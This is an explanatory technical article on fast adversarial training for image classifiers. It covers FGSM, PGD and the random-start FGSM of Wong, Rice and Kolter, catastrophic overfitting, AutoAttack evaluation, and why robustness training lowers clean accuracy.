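# Keeping clean accuracy in fast adversarial training: regularisation and adaptive schedules since Wong et al. (2020)

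## What is adversarial training, and how are its costs measured?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to give the same answer despite small malicious changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to make the current model err, and the model then learns from the altered image with its correct label. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because the attack must run again on every batch. Fast adversarial training uses a one-step attack, or another that needs about as little computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast Is Better than Free* that one step from a random starting point can be enough, though such training sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of nearly all robustness. Researchers have since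 looked for ways to prevent this collapse while keeping the speed and as much accuracy on ordinary images as possible.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The change can be invisible. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) caused a photograph classifier to make an error by changing each pixel value by about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. They also made larger changes to images of handwritten digits. A type of network that misclassified about 1% of the unaltered digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

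Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 in either direction.

Most experiments in this field use the same few small datasets and one network, ResNet-18. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Tiny-ImageNet is a cut-down version of the large ImageNet photograph collection and has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes (*Adversarial Vision Challenge*, 2018). ResNet-18 has 18 layers of learnable weights and over 10 million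 parameters (*Lecture Notes*, 2023). Its blocks add their input to their output, using the shortcut described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small. The loss, written ℓ, is a number that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that search. With xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label, f for the network and δ for the perturbation, the training problem becomes:

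minimise over θ:  Σᵢ [ maximum over δ, with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε, of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Adversarial training seeks the weights that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for that version, and the outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights. This formulation is useful because it does not assume a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for some image, no change within the budget can produce a high loss, whatever method the attacker uses.

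Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network. The exact problem is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so training uses the best perturbation that an attack finds. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, partly justifies this. It implies that the gradient of the loss at a true inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering that maximum. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions, because their loss is not differentiable everywhere and the attack reaches only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

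Adversarial training methods also differ in how much weight they give clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and altered images equally in the loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest serious attack comes from treating the loss as a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation,

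ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The budget limits each δⱼ separately, so an attacker can maximise each term on its own: set δⱼ to +ε where gⱼ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. That gives

δ = ε · sign(g)

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It needs one gradient and nothing else.

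For example, suppose a classifier with two features computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts "cat" when s is positive and "dog" otherwise. A cat at (0.5, 0.8) has a score of 0.2. Training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as the score falls, so its gradient at the cat is a positive multiple of (−2, 1). The signs of the gradient are (−1, +1), so with a budget of ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the input to (0.4, 0.9). The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the classifier now predicts "dog".

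The score fell by 0.3, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). This is the largest drop any permitted change can cause, since changing the first feature can lower the score by at most 0.2 and changing the second by at most 0.1. A single FGSM step is therefore optimal for a linear classifier like this one. Although the logistic loss is curved, it depends on the input only through s, so the signs of its gradient are the same at every point and recomputing the gradient would not change the attack.

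Random noise of the same size is far weaker. The four ways of moving both features by 0.1 change the score by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, which average to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with ε added or subtracted at random at each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

The effect also grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs whose weights have average size m, the score shifts by εmn. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so with ε = 8/255 a linear classifier's score could move by about 96 times the average size of its weights.

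### Several steps: projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. FGSM's success supported this explanation, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against it. Network outputs were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so the linear approximation that FGSM uses is less reliable there.

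Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that one step is guaranteed to be optimal when the gradient is constant throughout the permitted box around the image. Otherwise, the linear approximation behind the step has an error, which for a smooth loss grows with the square of the perturbation's length. For example, suppose that moving a single input by δ changes the loss by δ − 10δ², with ε = 0.1. The slope is positive at the starting point, so FGSM moves the full 0.1, where the loss has risen by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The largest possible rise is 0.025, at δ = 0.05.

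The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this, pulling the perturbation back inside the budget whenever it strays out. For one image x, with K steps of size α, training runs as follows:

```
δ = 0, or a random point with every value in [−ε, ε]
repeat K times:
    g = gradient of the loss at x + δ, with respect to the input
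    δ = δ + α · sign(g)
    δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)
update the weights θ using the loss at x + δ
```

In the made-up example, δ starts at zero and moves in steps of 0.02. It reaches 0.04 and then alternates between 0.04 and 0.06, where the loss has risen by 0.024, close to the largest possible rise. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, a setting known as PGD-7.

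Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD approximates the true maximum loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs reached many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence falls short of proof, since there could still be a much worse perturbation that gradient steps don't reach. They also trained networks on FGSM examples. These networks had no robustness to PGD at larger budgets, but FGSM was a reasonable substitute at smaller ones, where the loss is often close to linear across the whole box.

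### Two accuracies, and the choice of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack, with a stated budget, has altered them. Both are needed to judge a model. A model that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable under attack, but its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) list an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD-20, the twenty-step attack. A network trained with PGD-7 had 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy, so it was more robust but nearly eight points less accurate on clean images.

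Robust accuracy has to be reported with the name of the attack, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. The attack may have missed one. Accuracy under an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robustness, as Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) state formally in *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training*. For example, the same CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean accuracy, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

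Running PGD for more steps does not guarantee a reliable measure of robustness either. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under their improved PGD with cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell to 0.00% when the attack used a different loss aimed at particular wrong classes.

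Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss that does not change when a model scales all its class scores up or down.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the answer.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

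An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers cannot weaken the test of their own defence by tuning it badly. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points. The model of Wong and colleagues had a fairly small drop, from 46.06% to 43.21%, and its clean accuracy was 83.34%.

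AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, and a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that it remains a popular benchmark. AutoAttack can also reverse a ranking based on PGD. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods on CIFAR-10. Under PGD-50, the one-step method SSAT had 51.46% accuracy, ahead of standard PGD training at 46.31%. Under AutoAttack, SSAT had 38.33% and PGD training 44.33%.

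### Counting gradient passes

The basic unit of training computation is one forward and backward pass through the network, which computes a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch, to update the weights. FGSM training needs two, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, so an epoch (one run through the training data) takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs. PGD training with K steps needs K + 1 passes per batch, so PGD-7 needs eight.

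Measured training times roughly follow this count. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Shafahi and colleagues, who also proposed a shortcut called "free" adversarial training. It computes the gradients for the perturbation and the weights in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch m times in a row so that each image gets several attack steps, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of training steps constant.

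| Training | Passes per weight update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 1 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

PGD-7 took about seven times as long as ordinary training, a little under the eight that the count predicts.

Training time grows with the number of epochs as well as the number of passes per batch, and a method that adds a penalty to the loss may need extra gradients to compute it. Running times from different papers also reflect differences in hardware and network size, so comparisons are safest within a single codebase. Pan and Yao trained every method for 100 epochs, and on CIFAR-10 the random-start FGSM of Wong and colleagues took 1,902 seconds, while PGD training took 6,954 seconds. Memory can also be a limit. On Tiny-ImageNet, the random-start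 method needed 4.56 GB, while another fast method in the same comparison needed 21.21 GB.

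## What did Wong, Rice and Kolter show in 2020?

Before 2020, most researchers had given up on training with one-step attacks, because the resulting networks failed against PGD. "Free" adversarial training also takes a single signed step between weight updates, yet its networks withstood PGD. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point of the step made the difference, and tested this by adding a random start to FGSM. The resulting method, which later papers call FGSM-RS, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one graphics card. They judged it mainly by robust accuracy and training time, and hardly discussed the clean accuracy listed in their tables.

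### The clue in "free" training

Shafahi and colleagues combine the shared backward pass and the replayed batches in the following loop:

```
δ = 0, once, before training begins
for each batch, repeat m times:
    in one backward pass at x + δ, compute
        the gradient for the weights and the gradient g for the input
    update the weights θ
    δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
```

The loop never resets δ. When a new batch arrives, its images start with the perturbations left over from the previous batch.

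Replaying each batch more times lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing the replays from two to ten lowered it from 91.45% to 83.94%, while accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 33.92% to 46.31%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, four replays gave 64.45% clean accuracy and 43.40% under PGD-100, and eight replays lowered both, to 58.12% and 40.00%. Seeing the same images several times in a row accounts for only part of the loss in clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues also replayed batches in ordinary training, without attacks, and CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed above 87.25% even with sixteen replays.

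Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation computed for one batch should suit the next. They guessed that the leftover perturbation helped simply because it was not zero. If so, random noise would work as well and replay would be unnecessary.

### The FGSM-RS algorithm

For each image x in a batch, FGSM-RS does the following:

```
δ = a random point, each value uniform in [−ε, ε]
g = gradient of the loss at x + δ, with respect to the input
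δ = δ + α · sign(g)
δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)
update the weights θ using the loss at x + δ
```

The first line shifts every colour value by its own random amount within the budget. The second computes the gradient at the shifted image, and the third takes one signed step from there. Wong and colleagues recommend a step size of α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 for the usual budget of 8/255. This step can exceed the budget, so the fourth line clips the perturbation to keep it within the limit. The last line updates the weights as usual, and the next batch gets a new random start.

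The step size affects how often a perturbation ends at the limit of the budget. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is positive, the budget is 8 and the step is 10. If the random start is −2 or higher, the step takes the perturbation to at least +8, and clipping sets it to exactly +8. This happens for 10/16 of the possible starts, or 62.5%. The remaining starts end up evenly spread between +2 and +8. With a step of 16, even a start at −8 reaches +8, so every start ends there. Plain FGSM, which starts at zero and takes a step of 8, also ends at +8.

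Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017. Their method, R+FGSM, first moves every value up or down by exactly ε/2 and then takes a signed step of ε/2. Wong and colleagues compared it with their own method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using ten training runs each. R+FGSM's robust accuracy varied widely between runs, averaging 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points. Switching to a uniform random start raised the average to 72.92%. Adding a full-sized step raised it further to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points. The full-sized step without the uniform start did not help.

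They also checked robustness on MNIST without relying on an attack, using a formal verification method that can compute robust accuracy exactly for small networks. At a budget of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was 96.8% for FGSM-RS and 96.7% for PGD training, and both networks had 99.20% clean accuracy. The exact calculation took too long at 0.3, the budget used in training. At that budget, the FGSM-RS network scored 88.77% under PGD, but Croce and Hein later measured 82.93% with AutoAttack.

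### Borrowed speed-ups

Much of the speed came from techniques that entrants in DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, had developed for ordinary networks.

The most important was a cyclic learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A conventional schedule holds it at about 0.1 until accuracy levels off, then divides it by ten, and repeats this two or three times. Wong and colleagues' cyclic schedule raises the rate linearly from zero to a maximum halfway through training, then lowers it linearly back to zero. With 30 epochs and a maximum of 0.2, the rate reaches 0.2 at the end of epoch 15 and returns to zero at the end of epoch 30.

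*Super-Convergence* (Smith and Topin, 2017) had shown how much time this schedule can save. Their 56-layer network reached 92.4% on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 weight updates, whereas the conventional schedule peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000. In their CIFAR-10 runs with this network, the learning rate rose as high as 3. They argue that large learning rates act as regularisation, discouraging a network from fitting the quirks of its training data, so other regularisation has to be reduced. To find the maximum rate, they train briefly while slowly raising the rate and note where test accuracy peaks. Wong and colleagues chose the largest maximum at which the training loss did not diverge. It was 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD training but only 0.04 for "free" training, which benefited less from the schedule.

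Half-precision arithmetic also sped up training. It uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones for much of the calculation, which takes less memory and, on suitable hardware, less time. On ImageNet, it cut FGSM-RS training from 14.59 to 12.14 hours.

For ImageNet, they also increased the image size during training. The first six epochs used images resized to 160 pixels, the next six used 352 pixels and the last three used the entire image. An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last. All 15 epochs would have taken about 24 hours at the last phase's pace, so starting with smaller images roughly halved the time.

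These techniques and a smaller network contributed more to the six-minute training time than the one-step attack did. The published PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes on Wong and colleagues' hardware. Their own version of PGD-7 reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.49 minutes, about 284 times faster. It needed 10 epochs instead of 205, and each epoch took 105 seconds instead of 1,456. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS then cut the time to 6.34 minutes, a further factor of 2.8. "Free" training took 17.44 minutes. The comparison used robust accuracy as its only target, and Wong and colleagues set no minimum for clean accuracy.

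### Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results of Wong and colleagues for a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every model is a ResNet-18 trained with the cyclic schedule and half precision, and each result is an average of three runs. Training lasted 30 epochs for the FGSM variants, 40 for PGD-7 and 96 for "free" training. Wong and colleagues tested the models against PGD-50 with ten random restarts.

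| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM, zero start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM-RS, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM-RS, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM-RS, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
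| FGSM-RS, α = 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

The guess about the starting point was right for this setting. Both kinds of non-zero start raised robust accuracy from zero to over 42%, and clean accuracy stayed within a point of the zero-start result. Clean accuracy did not indicate failure, since the two networks with no robustness scored 85.18% and 86.05% on unaltered images.

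The recommended step size, 10/255, lowers clean accuracy. Compared with 8/255, it gained 2.05 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.51 points of clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues chose it because robust accuracy peaked there when they tried steps from 1/255 to 16/255. Training with steps above 11/255 ended in catastrophic overfitting. Someone who cared more about clean accuracy might reasonably prefer 8/255.

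The paper's abstract describes FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) as "as effective as PGD-based training". This is true relative to the published PGD-7 result of 87.30% clean and 45.80% robust accuracy, but that result came from a different network and a weaker test. Compared with the paper's own PGD-7 run, which used the same network and a similar schedule, FGSM-RS took much less compute and had 1.35 points higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 4.63 points lower.

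Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) found a similar pattern in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* when they adapted the method to perturbations limited by Euclidean length. One-step training took about a third as long as seven-step training. The networks it produced were more accurate under small perturbations and less accurate under large ones.

The short schedules may have lowered clean accuracy too. "Free" training had 85.96% clean accuracy in Shafahi and colleagues' long run and 78.38% in the short one, with almost the same robust accuracy (46.33% and 46.18%). The comparison is loose because the long run used a wider network and a twenty-step attack. Still, the short run gave the network little varied data to learn from. With eight replays per batch, its 96 epochs amount to only 12 passes through the training images, compared with 30 for FGSM-RS.

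Published figures for the recommended version's clean accuracy differ. Wong, Rice and Kolter report 86.06% beside the 46.06% robust accuracy in *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, the notes to their published code, but 83.81% in the paper. Croce and Hein measured 83.34% on the model they tested, which supports the paper's figure. They measured 86.11% for the published "free" model, whose robust accuracy fell to 41.47% under AutoAttack. In that test, FGSM-RS therefore had 1.74 points higher robust accuracy than the "free" model and 2.77 points lower clean accuracy.

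### The early-stopping rule

Catastrophic overfitting happens within an epoch or two, so it is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attack a single training batch of 128 images with PGD-5. If robust accuracy has suddenly dropped, they stop training and keep the network from before the drop. The check adds almost no training time because an epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches.

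The early-stopping rule rescued both failing set-ups in the table, but the resulting networks were poor. The zero-start network that stopped early had 14 points less clean accuracy and 5 points less robust accuracy than the full FGSM-RS run at α = 8/255. The learning rate is a likely reason. Judging by the running times, these runs stopped at around epoch 19 of 30 on average, when the rate was still nearly three-quarters of its maximum. They missed most of the second half of the cycle, in which smaller updates let the network settle. If the learning rate is the reason, the 14-point loss comes from stopping partway through this particular schedule, and early stopping could reduce clean accuracy by more or less under a different one.

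### ImageNet

On ImageNet, fast adversarial training had lower clean accuracy than "free" training at both perturbation budgets. Both methods trained a ResNet-50, and the test attack was again PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | "Free", m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
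| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | "Free", m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

FGSM-RS took less than a quarter of the time of "free" training and had similar robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at the smaller budget and 5 points lower at the larger one. Part of the time advantage came from using half precision for FGSM-RS (12.14 hours) and full precision for "free" training (52.20 hours). With half precision, "free" training took 38.76 hours, so FGSM-RS needed a little under a third of the time.

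The better clean accuracy of "free" training seems to depend on its longer run. Wong and colleagues tried it with the same speed-ups and about as much computation as FGSM-RS, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. With the better of two step sizes, it reached 50.48% clean and 27.81% robust accuracy, both lower than with FGSM-RS. However, they had not tuned the schedule for "free" training, and they warn against concluding that it is incompatible with the speed-ups.

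Training with an attack that takes more computation gave higher clean and robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with two-step PGD at 4/255 and got 64.13% clean accuracy and 36.32% under PGD-100, though this took about 3.5 times as long as their "free" training. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the ImageNet model of Wong and colleagues with 55.62% clean accuracy and 26.24% robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 in the same ranking has 76.52% clean accuracy, about 21 points higher, but no robustness.

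### The proposed explanation

Wong and colleagues suggested that one-step training works only if the training examples cover the whole perturbation budget. The set-ups that failed fit this idea. FGSM from a zero start and FGSM-RS with a step of 16/255 change every colour value by −ε or +ε, and R+FGSM changes each value by −ε, 0 or +ε. A network could learn to resist those changes and remain vulnerable to the ones in between. When they ran PGD on a network that had lost its robustness, the successful perturbations contained more intermediate values than those for a working network, where most values were near the limit.

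Wong and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and the notes to their code give some reason to doubt it. The notes list long training and fine-tuning with very small learning rates among the causes of failure. A long run with random starts covers the budget as well as a short one, so coverage alone cannot explain why length should matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later tested the hypothesis directly and rejected it.

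## Why does adversarial training lower clean accuracy at all?

Fast adversarial training can lower clean accuracy in three ways. First, training for robustness can itself reduce it. The PGD-7 network of Shafahi and colleagues trained for a long time without collapsing, but was still nearly eight points less accurate on clean images than an ordinarily trained network. Second, a shortened schedule can end training before the network has converged. Third, remedies for catastrophic overfitting can lower clean accuracy, as when Wong and colleagues' early-stopping rule left a network 14 points less accurate on clean images than a full FGSM-RS run. Only the first cause affects every method, including slow multi-step training, and researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy.

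### The loss grows with the perturbation budget

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a narrow residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at three budgets. They also tried batches that were half clean and half perturbed. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at the training budget.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Clean accuracy, half-clean batches | Robust accuracy (PGD), half-clean batches |
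|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points at 2/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255, so the loss grew somewhat faster than the perturbation budget. Half-clean batches recovered 5.2 of those 12.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points, so they mostly traded robustness for clean accuracy.

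Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.1 gave 99.36% clean accuracy, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell only at larger budgets, reaching 97.37% at 0.3.

### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

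- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

For example, let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, a third of η, so the average has the same sign as the label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on the weak features.

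Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that uses only this average is almost always wrong. The attack cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

A classifier could also combine the two kinds of feature, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits what any combination can achieve. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η,

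robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The cap is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

The proof depends on inputs whose strong and weak features point to different classes. In clean data this happens when the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak ones. Under attack it happens when the strong feature is right, so the classifier should follow the strong one instead. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, because the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class.

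With p = 0.95, the features disagree on 50 of 1,000 clean inputs. A classifier that makes at most 10 errors on the clean inputs can follow the strong feature on at most 10 of those 50, or 20%. Under attack, the features disagree on 950 inputs, and following the strong feature on 20% of them gives 190 correct answers, or 19% accuracy over all 1,000. On the other 50 attacked inputs, both features indicate the wrong class. A classifier could get some of these right only by making errors on clean inputs where the features agree, and those errors would add less robustness than the same number of errors on clean inputs where they disagree.

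More data cannot help in this task, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the exact distribution. The limit also does not come from a flaw in adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

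The task also suggests why the loss of clean accuracy grows with the budget ε. For a linear classifier, a feature is roughly worth using only if its average correlation with the label is at least ε, so a larger budget rules out more features. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in linear classifiers that separate the digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. This supports the mechanism on real images, though very simple ones. Nobody has measured p or η for CIFAR-10, so the theorem sets no limit on accuracy for that dataset.

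*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the task itself, arguing that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. With the numbers above, the shifted weak features are such strong evidence for the wrong class that even someone who knew the distribution would choose it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, point out that image experiments differ because people usually can't see the perturbations, so the right answer should stay the same.

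Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the appeal to human vision, noting that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a classifier that ignored those features would be robust and somewhat less accurate. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, but it is a conjecture.

### Separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether CIFAR-10 images of different classes are close enough to force a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, the same measure that defines the perturbation budget. The closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart (about 54/255), and the closest pair of a test image and a training image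 from different classes was 0.220 apart. Perturbing both images in a pair by 8/255 can close a gap of at most 16/255, so it cannot make the two images identical.

They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart and the budget is at most r. The classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. This works because a perturbation of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. For the CIFAR-10 measurements, r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. The theorem doesn't cover the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

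The measurements rule out conflicts between labelled images at a budget of 8/255 as an explanation for CIFAR-10, but they don't show how to train a better network. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image a class could contain, and a training set holds only a sample. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured existing datasets, whereas perfect accuracy on all future images would require the classes to be separated across the whole distribution.

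A robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial two-class tasks. Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, averaged over the family, is below 51%, barely better than guessing. One easily learned feature determines the label in every task but does not withstand the attack. The robust features also determine the label, but by a rule that differs from task to task and cannot be learned from the training examples. The theorem shows that separation between classes is not enough to make robustness learnable, though it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is like these tasks.

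### Too few training images

Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) reported that an adversarially trained network classified 100% of CIFAR-10 training images correctly, both clean and under attack. On test images, it had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, compared with 95.2% and 3.5% for an ordinarily trained network. The adversarially trained network was therefore large enough to fit the robust objective, and clean and robust accuracy did not conflict on the training images. It lost clean accuracy because it generalised less well to new images. Yang and colleagues similarly found that clean accuracy was 16.3 points lower on test images than on training images after adversarial training, compared with 6.2 points after ordinary training.

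*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a small regression problem to explain how training on perturbed images can make a network worse on clean ones, even when the perturbed images are labelled correctly. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of three input values with true weights (1, 0, 0). Among all the weights that fit its data, the learner chooses those with the smallest sum of squares.

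1. The learner sees the input (0, 0, 1) with target 0, and chooses the weights (0, 0, 0).
2. It then also sees (1, 1, 0) with the correct target 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0).
3. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to ½, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to ½.

If the second input value has nine times the variance of the first in the test data, adding the correct example raises the expected squared error from 1 to ¼ + 9 × ¼ = 2.5. This happens because the learner's preference for small weights makes it split the correction between the first two weights, when only the first was wrong. One more example, such as (1, 0, 0) with target 1, fixes all three weights and brings the error to zero, so the trade-off in this problem comes from having too little data.

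The 2019 paper illustrates the same effect with an example closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and most data points lie at the centres of the steps. Ordinary training on a few points fits a straight line through them, which is accurate at the other centres. Robust training also has to make the function flat around each training point, and the resulting curve is inaccurate where there are no training points. With enough points, robust training does better than ordinary training. When Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the staircase with a level line, so that the robust function was also simple, robust training did better at every sample size.

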